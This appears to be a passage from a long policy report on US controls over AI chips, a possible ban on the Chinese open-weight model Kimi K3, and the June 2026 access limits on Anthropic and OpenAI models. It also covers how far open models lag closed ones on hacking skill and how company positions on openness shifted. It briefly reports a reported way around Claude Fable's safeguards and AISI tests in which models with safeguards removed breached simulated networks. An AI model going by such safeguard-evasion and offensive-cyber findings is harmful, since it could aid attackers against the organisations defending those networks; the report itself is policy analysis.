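where t is the training time, C the total computation, n the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second and u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 40% is a reasonable guess for u. On those assumptions, 750 chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations of the largest Chinese training runs.

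A Chinese developer could stay under the limit and still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, or fine-tune a larger one, but it couldn't keep up with the most advanced models this way. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The same work would take about five months on 750 similar chips.

A company can't avoid the limit by spreading one large training run over several connected data centres, because the rule counts linked centres together. According to the Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule also covers indirect access, such as a Singaporean customer renting chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Chip sellers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. Data centres that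 already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computing used only for systems that recommend products or content is exempt.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on to China.

Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The House has passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, but it has not become law. BIS nonetheless maintains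 that its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023. A data centre that loses its Chinese customers would have good grounds to sue.

Even if the rule survives, it can't affect K3 or any other model already trained. It may make later Chinese models weaker or slower to arrive. But it could also give Chinese developers more reason to publish weights, since a company without enough chips to serve its own customers can let foreign hosts serve them.

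### A ban on Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. If the Commerce Department banned American companies from using, hosting or distributing the model from January 2027, people everywhere would already have had five months to copy the weights.

In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States, but did not penalise people who kept using them. A similar ban on Moonshot's K3 would achieve less, because people can get the model without buying anything from the company. The department would have to directly forbid people from hosting or using it.

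Under the ban, a startup that runs a coding assistant on K3 would have to switch models. If the assistant produces 2 billion output tokens a month, the startup pays $30,000 at Moonshot's July price. It would pay $100,000 for the same number of tokens from Claude Fable and $8,800 from GLM-5.2. The real bills would differ, because American hosts set their own prices and models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Still, if the ban named only K3, the startup's cheapest choice might well be another Chinese model, such as GLM-5.2.

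If the ban covered all Chinese models, the startup could try an American open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam. It would have to repeat its tests and might end up with a worse product. Brookings argues that bans like this invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares them with the tariffs that have kept Chinese electric cars out of America and raised prices there. But American open-weight developers need revenue to fund their next models, and a ban would bring them some customers.

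Large cloud hosts would be the easiest companies to police, because few can run K3 for thousands of customers and the government knows who they are. They could stop offering it within days. But they also rent out empty servers where customers can install whatever they like. If a restriction covered those servers too, a host would have to search its customers' private files or accept liability for something it can't see. Ball warned that if big hosts dropped Chinese models altogether because of legal risk, startups would move to "sketchier providers", where their data would probably be less safe.

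Derivative models would cause disputes over what the ban covers. An American company might have fine-tuned K3 on medical records and renamed it. If the ban covers only Moonshot's original files, that company can keep using its model, and anyone else can avoid the ban by making a trivial change to the weights. If the ban covers everything derived from K3, it could also apply to a small American model trained partly on K3's answers. Its seller may have obtained those answers from a public dataset without knowing their source.

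Investigators could sometimes prove that one model was derived from another by comparing their weights, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. That doesn't work for a distilled model, which has its own weights, and a company that keeps its product closed won't hand over its weights without a legal order. NTIA noted in 2024 that altering a model takes much less skill and computing power than training one, so there could soon be far more derivatives than anyone could examine.

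A ban on Chinese models would barely affect a criminal group abroad, which could keep its copy of K3, or get one from a foreign website, and run it on servers in a country that ignores American law. A criminal inside the United States would be breaking one more law, which is unlikely to deter someone already planning to break into a hospital's network. Some victims might be worse off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July, and a ban without an exception for security work would have made that illegal.

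The ban would therefore make American companies less dependent on Moonshot and reduce the damage from any backdoor in K3. Both aims are legitimate, though procurement rules could achieve much of the second at lower cost. The ban would do almost nothing to protect against people who misuse K3.

### Are model weights speech?

A company or researcher who challenged such a ban in court would probably rely on the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

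Weights are less obviously a form of speech. People don't read them to learn what their author thinks, so a judge might see them as closer to a machine than to an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and requiring government permission to do so would resemble the licensing of publications, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. By that reasoning, courts would be more likely to uphold a narrow rule against publishing models that can carry out serious cyberattacks than a rule against open weights in general.

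A ban on using a Chinese model raises a further problem because Americans have some right to receive ideas from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from other countries only to people who asked for it. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied mainly on the danger that China could collect data about the app's 170 million American users.

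That reason would not apply when an American company runs K3 on its own servers, since Moonshot receives no data. The government would need another reason, such as the risk of backdoors, but it has published no evidence of any in K3. The model's censorship would be a particularly weak legal basis, because banning a model for repeating the Communist Party's views would restrict it for the opinions in its output, which is the kind of restriction the First Amendment most clearly forbids.

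It is uncertain how the courts would rule. Procurement bans and chip controls are much less likely to be struck down, because the government can generally choose what software it buys, and chip controls restrict hardware rather than publication.

### Who could enforce the limits?

Enforcing a lawful ban still requires detecting violations. The July open letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that modified versions of a model are hard to trace. Even an unaltered copy of K3 on a private server looks like any other large collection of files and sends no signal when someone uses it.

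Investigators would have to rely on audits, contracts and whistleblowers. These work reasonably well against a large company, which has a lot to lose and many people who might talk, but badly against a small group using a rented server.

Regulating hosts may reach criminals better than banning models by country of origin, because most people who want to misuse K3 have to rent hardware. A government could require hosts to check who rents large amounts of computing power and to close accounts that customers use for attacks, whichever model they run, including American ones. This would leave lawful startups alone, but it would fail against hosts in uncooperative countries and people who own their hardware. It would also become less useful for controlling any given level of ability as smaller models catch up. If Epoch AI is right that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about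 a year, people might be able to run a model as capable as K3 at home by the summer of 2027.

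## How long limits on closed models hold when open models follow

The US government can still restrict Claude or GPT because their developers keep the weights. In June 2026, officials held back models from two American companies. Critics say such restrictions are pointless if a free model will soon do the same things. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made this argument after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, warning that other countries would not follow American rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

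### The June limits

On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Screening every user would have been complicated, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that this revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without any trick. This is a marginal-risk argument, much like those open-weight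 developers use. If Anthropic was right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. But the company was judging its own product, and officials had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's claim.

Officials relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June they let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable returned worldwide after being unavailable for less than three weeks. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

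On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 organisations and told officials who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

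How voluntary this was is disputed. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, while a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Trump's executive order of 2 June does bar mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request because Anthropic had just lost two models for two weeks.

### Did the order drive customers to open models?

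On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The newspaper Dawn reported the fall alongside the June order, but the figures do not show that the order drove customers away.

Most of the fall seems to have come earlier. On 14 April, CodeSOTA (2026), a small site that tracks AI models, put Google at about 13%, Anthropic at 12% and OpenAI at 10%, which adds up to 35%. If the two sources count in the same way, the part of the fall that came before mid-April is

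(55 − 35) / (55 − 33) = 20 / 22 ≈ 91%

Rounding and differences in counting could change this a lot, but most of the decline is still unlikely to have come after 12 June. Anthropic did not release Fable until June, so customers in the spring could not have been reacting to its loss.

Price is a better explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. Several American developers had also switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, so their customers noticed the cost more. DigitalToday reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta capped their use of AI or steered staff towards cheaper models.

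Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, finds that use of open models also jumps when developers launch new ones and then settles at a higher level. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, so even a shift in late June might have been due more to that model than to the order.

A falling share doesn't mean that customers left, either. Google's and Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter grew several-fold in the year to April, but their shares fell because total traffic grew faster. A company whose traffic triples while total traffic grows sixfold loses half its share.

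If the order had caused most of the change, we might also expect some recovery once Fable came back. There was no sign of one in August, when all American models together had about 30% of OpenRouter's traffic (Fortune, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the timing, because customers who had switched may not have bothered to switch back.

The order may still have changed how companies plan. Oren Michels, who runs the startup Barndoor AI, told Dawn that large companies no longer buy from a single AI developer. A company that adds a second supplier as a backup might barely use it at first, so the effect wouldn't appear in June's figures.

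### What a limit can delay

Suppose a closed developer builds a model with a new ability, a limit keeps the public from using it for D months, and an open-weight model matches it after L months. The limit then delays wide access by

min(D, L)

Limiting a closed model can't delay access to its capabilities for longer than open models lag behind it, because after that anyone can download an equivalent. Officials lifted the June limits before any open model caught up. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13, while AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

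The lag matters more for a limit with no end date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. If open models took four to seven months to match it, they would do so between early August and early November 2026. In June, Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

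No published test shows that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by early November. The strongest candidate is Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and K3 completed it in July, once in ten attempts. If a single completion counts, which is a very loose standard, an open model followed in under four months.

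But a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's lead over K3 could be luck. If the two models were equally good and succeeded four times between them, GPT-5.5 would do at least this much better by chance about 29% of the time. The same calculation gives about 3% for Mythos Preview, so its lead over K3 is probably real.

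The results on writing exploits are similar. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in testing by UK AISI and CAISI, far below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored slightly differently in the two rounds of testing, so the results are not perfectly comparable, but the gap between K3 and Mythos Preview is much larger than that difference.

GLM-5.3 came later and may be closer to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. If we count back from August, when Z.ai began its staged release, those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If we count back from October, when Epoch published the estimate, they date from March or April, and even this later range only just reaches the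 announcement.

The limit on Mythos Preview has therefore probably delayed access to similar hacking skills without safeguards for more than seven months. Another company's closed model caught up much sooner. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. The public could use Sol from 9 July, three months after Anthropic's announcement, though OpenAI still filters and monitors what users do with it. Critics are right that limiting one company's model does little while its rivals release equally good ones, but in this case the rival was an American company with a closed model.

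Closed models have also kept improving. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027 if the lag were four to seven months, though what happened with Mythos Preview suggests those dates are early.

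A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. AISI estimated early in 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling about every five months. On that trend, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/5)

than open models L months behind them. The factor is about 1.7 for a lag of four months and 2.6 for a lag of seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the real difference is probably larger. Open models could keep exactly the same lag and still fall further behind in what they can do.

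### What the delay is worth

A temporary limit on closed models can still protect organisations, because a few months can be enough to fix a flaw before attackers get a better tool. Sacks misses this benefit because he judges a temporary limit as if it were meant to be permanent. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

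Open models also give attackers a cheaper tool. In AISI's tests, a full-length attack run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Defenders have good reason to make their repairs before the open models arrive.

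The delay helps only if defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime. Anthropic's limit in April met that condition, since its partners could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws while most attackers could not. The government's order in June did not meet it at first, because Anthropic had to cut off defenders along with everyone else. Officials let about 100 organisations back in two weeks later. The June order was therefore badly designed as a way to give defenders time.

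Small organisations benefit least from any such delay, because they rarely get early access. They may have no time left to prepare for the attacks that K3 can already carry out.

### If closed developers pause

A slowdown is different from a limit on access, because the closed models stop improving. If open developers are L months behind and the closed developers pause for P months, the remaining gap is about

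L − rP

where r is the pace at which the open developers advance during the pause, compared with their pace before it. At r = 1 they continue as before, and at r = 0.5 they advance half as fast.

| Lag before the pause (L) | Followers' pace (r) | Gap after a three-month pause | Pause that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 2.5 months | 8 months |
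| 7 months | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 5.5 months | 14 months |

These gaps are measured in months of progress at the speed before the pause, so followers with a 2.5-month gap left, moving at half that speed, would need another five months to catch up if the pause continued. The calculation applies only if the closed companies stop developing better models. If they only stop releasing them, the public gap shrinks but they keep their private lead.

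In the first row, a pause gives everyone three more months before anyone goes beyond today's best models. But when the closed developers start again, they are only one month ahead of open models. If they then build something dangerous and both sides return to their old speeds, defenders have one month to prepare before open models match it, instead of the four they would have had before the pause. A pause by American companies alone therefore gains time now but uses up time that defenders might need later, which is a better objection to it than the claim that it achieves nothing.

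How bad that is depends mostly on r, which nobody has measured. A pause could lower r because open developers learn from closed models. Moonshot can't train on the answers of a model that Anthropic hasn't built, and it doesn't find out that a new method works. But open developers could still distill the closed models that already exist, so r might stay close to 1 for a while and then drop as they run out of things to learn from those models.

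K3's weakness at writing exploits, which The Decoder tentatively linked to distillation, offers a little support for this. The weakness may arise because closed models refuse to give detailed answers about exploits, which leaves less for a follower to learn from. If so, limits on a closed model's hacking answers would delay open models too, and L would partly depend on the limits themselves. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking, so K3's results are inconclusive.

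Other pressures could keep r high or raise it above 1. Customers of a paused American company might switch to Moonshot, giving it more money to spend on training. Open developers can also use AI to speed up their own research. Willison mentions that K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. Chip controls push r down, since developers without enough computing power can't take full advantage of a rival's pause.

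### Including the followers

Many people who build frontier models want some way to slow down. On 28 July, a day after Amodei published his position on open weights, employees of frontier AI companies released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic supported it as a company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The signatories worry that companies under intense competitive pressure are using AI to automate AI research, which could make progress too fast to control.

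They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is meant to make a coordinated slowdown possible, and it doesn't commit American companies to stopping while others continue. K3 is therefore a weaker argument against the letter than against a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

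Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, and Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. Evaluators at Anthropic would not slow Moonshot. If only American companies coordinated their pace, their lead would shrink every month, as in the table. Global cooperation is the part of his plan that could lower r directly. If the open developers also agreed to pause, r would be zero and the gap would stay at L for as long as the pause lasted.

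Open developers could also make a narrower agreement to keep training but wait before publishing the weights of any model above an agreed level of hacking skill. Other countries could check this more easily than a limit on training, because releases are public. A six-month wait would turn a six-month lag behind closed models into a year for anyone who wanted a model without safeguards. It would not address Amodei's fear that the Chinese army will get powerful models in secret, since developers could still hand over the weights privately.

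There is some reason to think Beijing might accept such a deal. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models at the level of Mythos risky, "China will also not want them to be open". The Chinese government has already drafted rules that would give it a procedure for blocking a release. At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped for a global agreement on AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). He also said he would put the subject at the top of the agenda in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the United States.

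An agreement at the G20 is still only a hope, and it would be fragile. One developer could end the delay by publishing a single model, and the others would then have little reason to keep waiting. The developers furthest behind would be the most tempted to publish, because they have the most to gain from attention and outside users. On the other hand, very few companies can train an open model near the frontier, and most of them answer to the Chinese government.

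## How companies and commentators changed their positions on openness

An agreement to delay open releases would require companies to keep a promise about openness for years. OpenAI and Meta have both changed their policies over similar periods, in roughly opposite directions, and several well-known commentators have changed their views too. Critics usually attribute such changes to money and are sometimes right, but there are other explanations, each of which needs its own evidence.

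Someone who changed their position may have been persuaded by new evidence about what models can do. That is easier to believe if they said beforehand what would change their mind, or if people with different interests reached the same conclusion. A company's commercial position may have changed, which should show in what it sells or tells investors. A commentator may have a new employer or office, and their earlier writing can show whether they already held the view. People may also be answering a new question. In 2024 they mostly argued over whether developers should publish powerful models. By July 2026 they were often arguing over whether the government should ban Americans from using Chinese ones, and someone could oppose both publication and a ban without having changed their mind.

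Dates alone can't separate these explanations, because several things usually change at once.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023: withholds GPT-4's weights and most technical details | January 2025: Sam Altman says it has been "on the wrong side of history"; August 2025: publishes gpt-oss |
| Meta | July 2024: Mark Zuckerberg calls open source the path forward for AI | July 2025: he promises to be careful about what Meta publishes; April 2026: Muse Spark is closed; August 2026: Muse Glimmer is open |
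| Anthropic | July 2023: Dario Amodei warns about large open models and asks for testing and chip controls | July 2026: he repeats both requests, adds action on distillation and rejects a ban |
| Dean Ball, policy writer | Late 2024: America should lead in open-source AI unless it becomes too dangerous | July 2026: that point is getting close, and a world of open models may end in "full AI communism" |
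| Nathan Lambert, open-model researcher | March 2026: closed models will pull further ahead | July 2026: the gap has shrunk, and the best models should stay closed for their first months |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Before 2023: supports open science and open-source tools | July 2024: publishing much more capable models could be dangerous |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Before May 2023: works at Google and says little in public about AI's dangers | Since then: compares publishing large models to selling nuclear weapons in a shop |

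### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open before the company had anything to sell. In January 2016, weeks after its founding, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He argued that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sutskever still wanted to share everything in the short term, because it helped OpenAI recruit researchers. In its public charter of 2018, the company also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

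These texts are the best evidence that OpenAI's later secrecy was not purely commercial. But they also show that Sutskever treated the lab's early openness largely as a way to hire people.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but at first published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. New evidence, or at least the absence of bad news, explains this change well. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, so investment did not simply make the company secretive. But GPT-2 had little commercial value, so OpenAI lost little by publishing it.

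OpenAI has given both commercial and safety reasons for restricting its models. When it offered GPT-3 in June 2020, only as a paid service, it said that the revenue would fund its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily. In March 2023 it withheld even GPT-4's size, citing both competition and safety. Nothing it published shows whether either reason would have been enough without the other.

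While answering questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority. He also praised R1 and said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

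R1 could have influenced him because it suggested that secrecy protected OpenAI's methods less than the company had hoped, or because it was a free competitor. Either would have been a good reason to publish a decent model, so we can't tell from OpenAI's behaviour which mattered more.

OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept the much stronger GPT-5 closed. This choice shows that OpenAI had changed its mind about whether to publish any open model, but still thought its best model should stay closed. Its researchers tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but only after the company had decided to publish an open model, so the results can't have caused that decision.

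In August 2026 Altman told a podcast that trading liberty for safety had always been "a long-term net loss" for humanity, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). He was talking about the danger that one company or government might control AI, so the remark should not be read as a policy on weights. Taken literally, it would imply that OpenAI was wrong to release GPT-2 in stages and to delay gpt-oss for safety tests.

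### Meta

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial reasons for publishing its Llama models. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama would not undercut its revenue. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as its apps had depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He also argued that openness would make AI safer.

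He had already said that Meta might stop publishing its models if they became too dangerous, as Ball pointed out a few months later in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*. A company that states such a condition in advance can more credibly claim to be following it later.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that AI systems far more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that his thinking had not changed much, because Meta had never published everything. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

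The investor call is better evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons than the essay, because he had little to gain by inventing a self-interested reason. The call doesn't show that his safety concern was insincere. His claim that little had changed is only partly fair. Meta had kept some systems private before, but in 2024 he had presented open release as the company's general direction, and in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

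Safety is a weak explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed after the summer of 2026. In the Interconnects article *Kimi K3*, Lambert ranked developers by their best models in July 2026 and placed Meta sixth with Muse Spark 1.1, below the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If his ranking is right, publishing Meta's model would probably have added little to what people could soon download. But a model with a lower overall ranking can still have a particular dangerous skill, and GLM-5.2 did not yet exist when Meta first decided in April to keep Muse Spark closed.

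Meta then signed the July letter in defence of open weights and published Muse Glimmer in August. Like OpenAI, it now publishes some models and keeps others closed, which is close to what Zuckerberg told investors a year earlier. The reason he gave in 2024 suggests a way to test the commercial explanation. If Meta comes to earn a lot from selling access to its closed models, publishing equally good ones would reduce that income, as it already would for OpenAI.

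### Has Anthropic been consistent?

In his July 2026 statement, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also wrote that he and the company had consistently supported their three proposed measures, on chips, distillation and testing. His earlier statements support most of this.

Testifying to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei recommended securing the supply of advanced chips and creating a testing regime for new and more powerful models. When senators asked about open-source AI, he said it was generally good for science and smaller models posed little problem, but ever larger open models were leading down a dangerous path. He did not ask for a ban. He took much the same position three years later, when he praised open models without dangerous capabilities and wanted tests for the rest.

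The claim is much weaker for distillation. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued for stricter chip controls but expressly took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Anthropic published its detailed accusations in February 2026. It may have been worried earlier in private, but its public campaign against distillation is clearly newer than its support for testing and chip controls. New evidence is a natural explanation, since Anthropic says it found the fraudulent accounts in its own records. Distillation also threatened its business, and under either explanation we would expect Anthropic to speak out once it had found the accounts.

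His tone has varied more than his policy. In a July 2025 podcast he called a model's openness a "red herring" and said he cared only whether the model was better than Anthropic's. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that free models with advanced hacking skills were "a serious concern", according to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*. A month later he called harmless open models a public good. These remarks don't contradict one another, because the first was about competition, the second about misuse and the third about the value of ordinary models.

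Anthropic's consistency doesn't show whether its view comes from belief or commercial interest, because the two have never conflicted for long enough to compare them. The company has always sold closed models and has always worried about open ones near the frontier. The proposed ban on Chinese models was the best test of its motives. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but he opposed it anyway. This is evidence that his stated belief is sincere, though the measures he prefers would also weaken Chinese competitors.

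### What the July letter can tell us about business models

On the afternoon of 24 July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 signatories of the open letter. Altman welcomed the letter on X the same day and, according to NDTV Profit's *'US Must Win The AI Race'*, wrote that he wanted America to win in both open-source and proprietary models.

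Accounts differ on when OpenAI signed. News Anyway cites Business Insider's count of 32 signatories on Friday evening, including OpenAI, and says Google signed on Saturday. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says both joined over the weekend after originally abstaining. Depending on the account, OpenAI was a few hours or a couple of days late. Its executives may have hesitated, its lawyers may have been slow, or the organisers may not have asked it in time. No public evidence shows which, and the delay is too short to mean much.

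Axios argued that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips and benefits from every additional model, while Anthropic sells access to Claude. But Axios noted two days later that OpenAI and Google, which signed, still depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic. Business model alone therefore can't explain the difference between those two companies and Anthropic.

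Signing may simply have been easier for OpenAI and Google. They had their own open models to defend, gpt-oss and Gemma, while Anthropic has never published Claude's weights. The letter also did not require anyone to publish anything.

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members agreed to contribute research, code and models to shared security tools. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* notes that OpenAI and Google did not join. Their absence fits the idea that companies with closed models will support openness in principle but do less in practice. Yet SpaceXAI, which sells access to its Grok models, was a founding member. A company can have many reasons for not joining a competitor's or supplier's project, so membership is only a slightly better test of support for openness than the letter.

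### "Full AI communism"

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, who was then working for OpenAI, posted six observations about the model on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. The fourth contained the most quoted sentence of the July argument. Ball wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably lead to "full AI communism", and he called that future a "dystopian hellscape".

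Ball's prediction about who will pay for AI starts from the cost of training. He argued that if customers can get nearly the same model free, closed developers earn less and investors put less money into chips and data centres. He therefore called open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow the development of more powerful models. He expected the state to pay for the next model and provide AI as public infrastructure. He said that while he worked in government, many self-described supporters of fast AI development had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups would train models there at a subsidy and then give them away.

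The rest of Ball's post is milder than the famous phrase. He praised K3, rejected the idea that distillation explained its performance, and said he might himself accept open models at that level of risk. He called talk of banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion". But he predicted that the Trump administration would use vague warnings to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models, and called this its "best strategy". Many readers took that as advice. Ball later said he was not advocating it, and he and OpenAI said his comments were not the company's position, according to Mint.

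Ball had supported open models for years. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, he argued early in 2024 against rules that would limit public access to models, because he didn't see how keeping the public uninformed made anyone safer. That November he co-wrote an article for Just Security, listed on the site's *Dean W. Ball* page, with a title stating that the United States must win the global open-source AI race.

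Ball gave his reasons most fully in *On Civilizational Triumph*, from late 2024. Programmers everywhere use languages built from English words, and much of their software carries licences that Americans wrote. Ball thought this gave the United States enormous influence, and that the country could repeat that success only by leading in open-source AI. He also warned that eliminating open models at the frontier would leave the most powerful technology ever developed in the hands of the largest corporations. But he added that "the day may come when frontier AI really is too dangerous to open source".

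According to 80,000 Hours, Ball worked in the White House for five months in 2025 and was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. The plan supported open models, so his position on openness did not visibly change during that time.

In March 2026, when Dean Ball was working at a think tank, the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In an interview that month, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said the declaration would probably help open models in the long run, because people would want AI that no government could switch off. He called open weights an "insurance policy". He described a global consortium that might fund open models as "a socialist outcome", and thought a world in which models became commodities would be "really bleak".

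Ball announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*), so he had stated the economic objection in public at least three months before he took the job. This is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI gave him the opinion. It can't show that the job had no effect, since an employer may hire someone partly for views it likes, or influence which views they emphasise. In March Ball discussed both the dangers of state control and the value of open models as insurance against it. In July he repeated the dangers but didn't mention open models as insurance.

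Ball took a somewhat more balanced position in a follow-up, which thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reprints. He stood by what he had written in 2024, but thought that models were approaching the point he had described then. Without a major breakthrough in safety, he expected the national security consequences of publishing frontier weights to become too severe, though he didn't think they were yet. He had named this condition before he joined either the government or OpenAI, so new evidence about capability plausibly explains his growing caution. He had also changed his position on regulation, opposing a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supporting its successor in 2025 after the new reasoning models impressed him.

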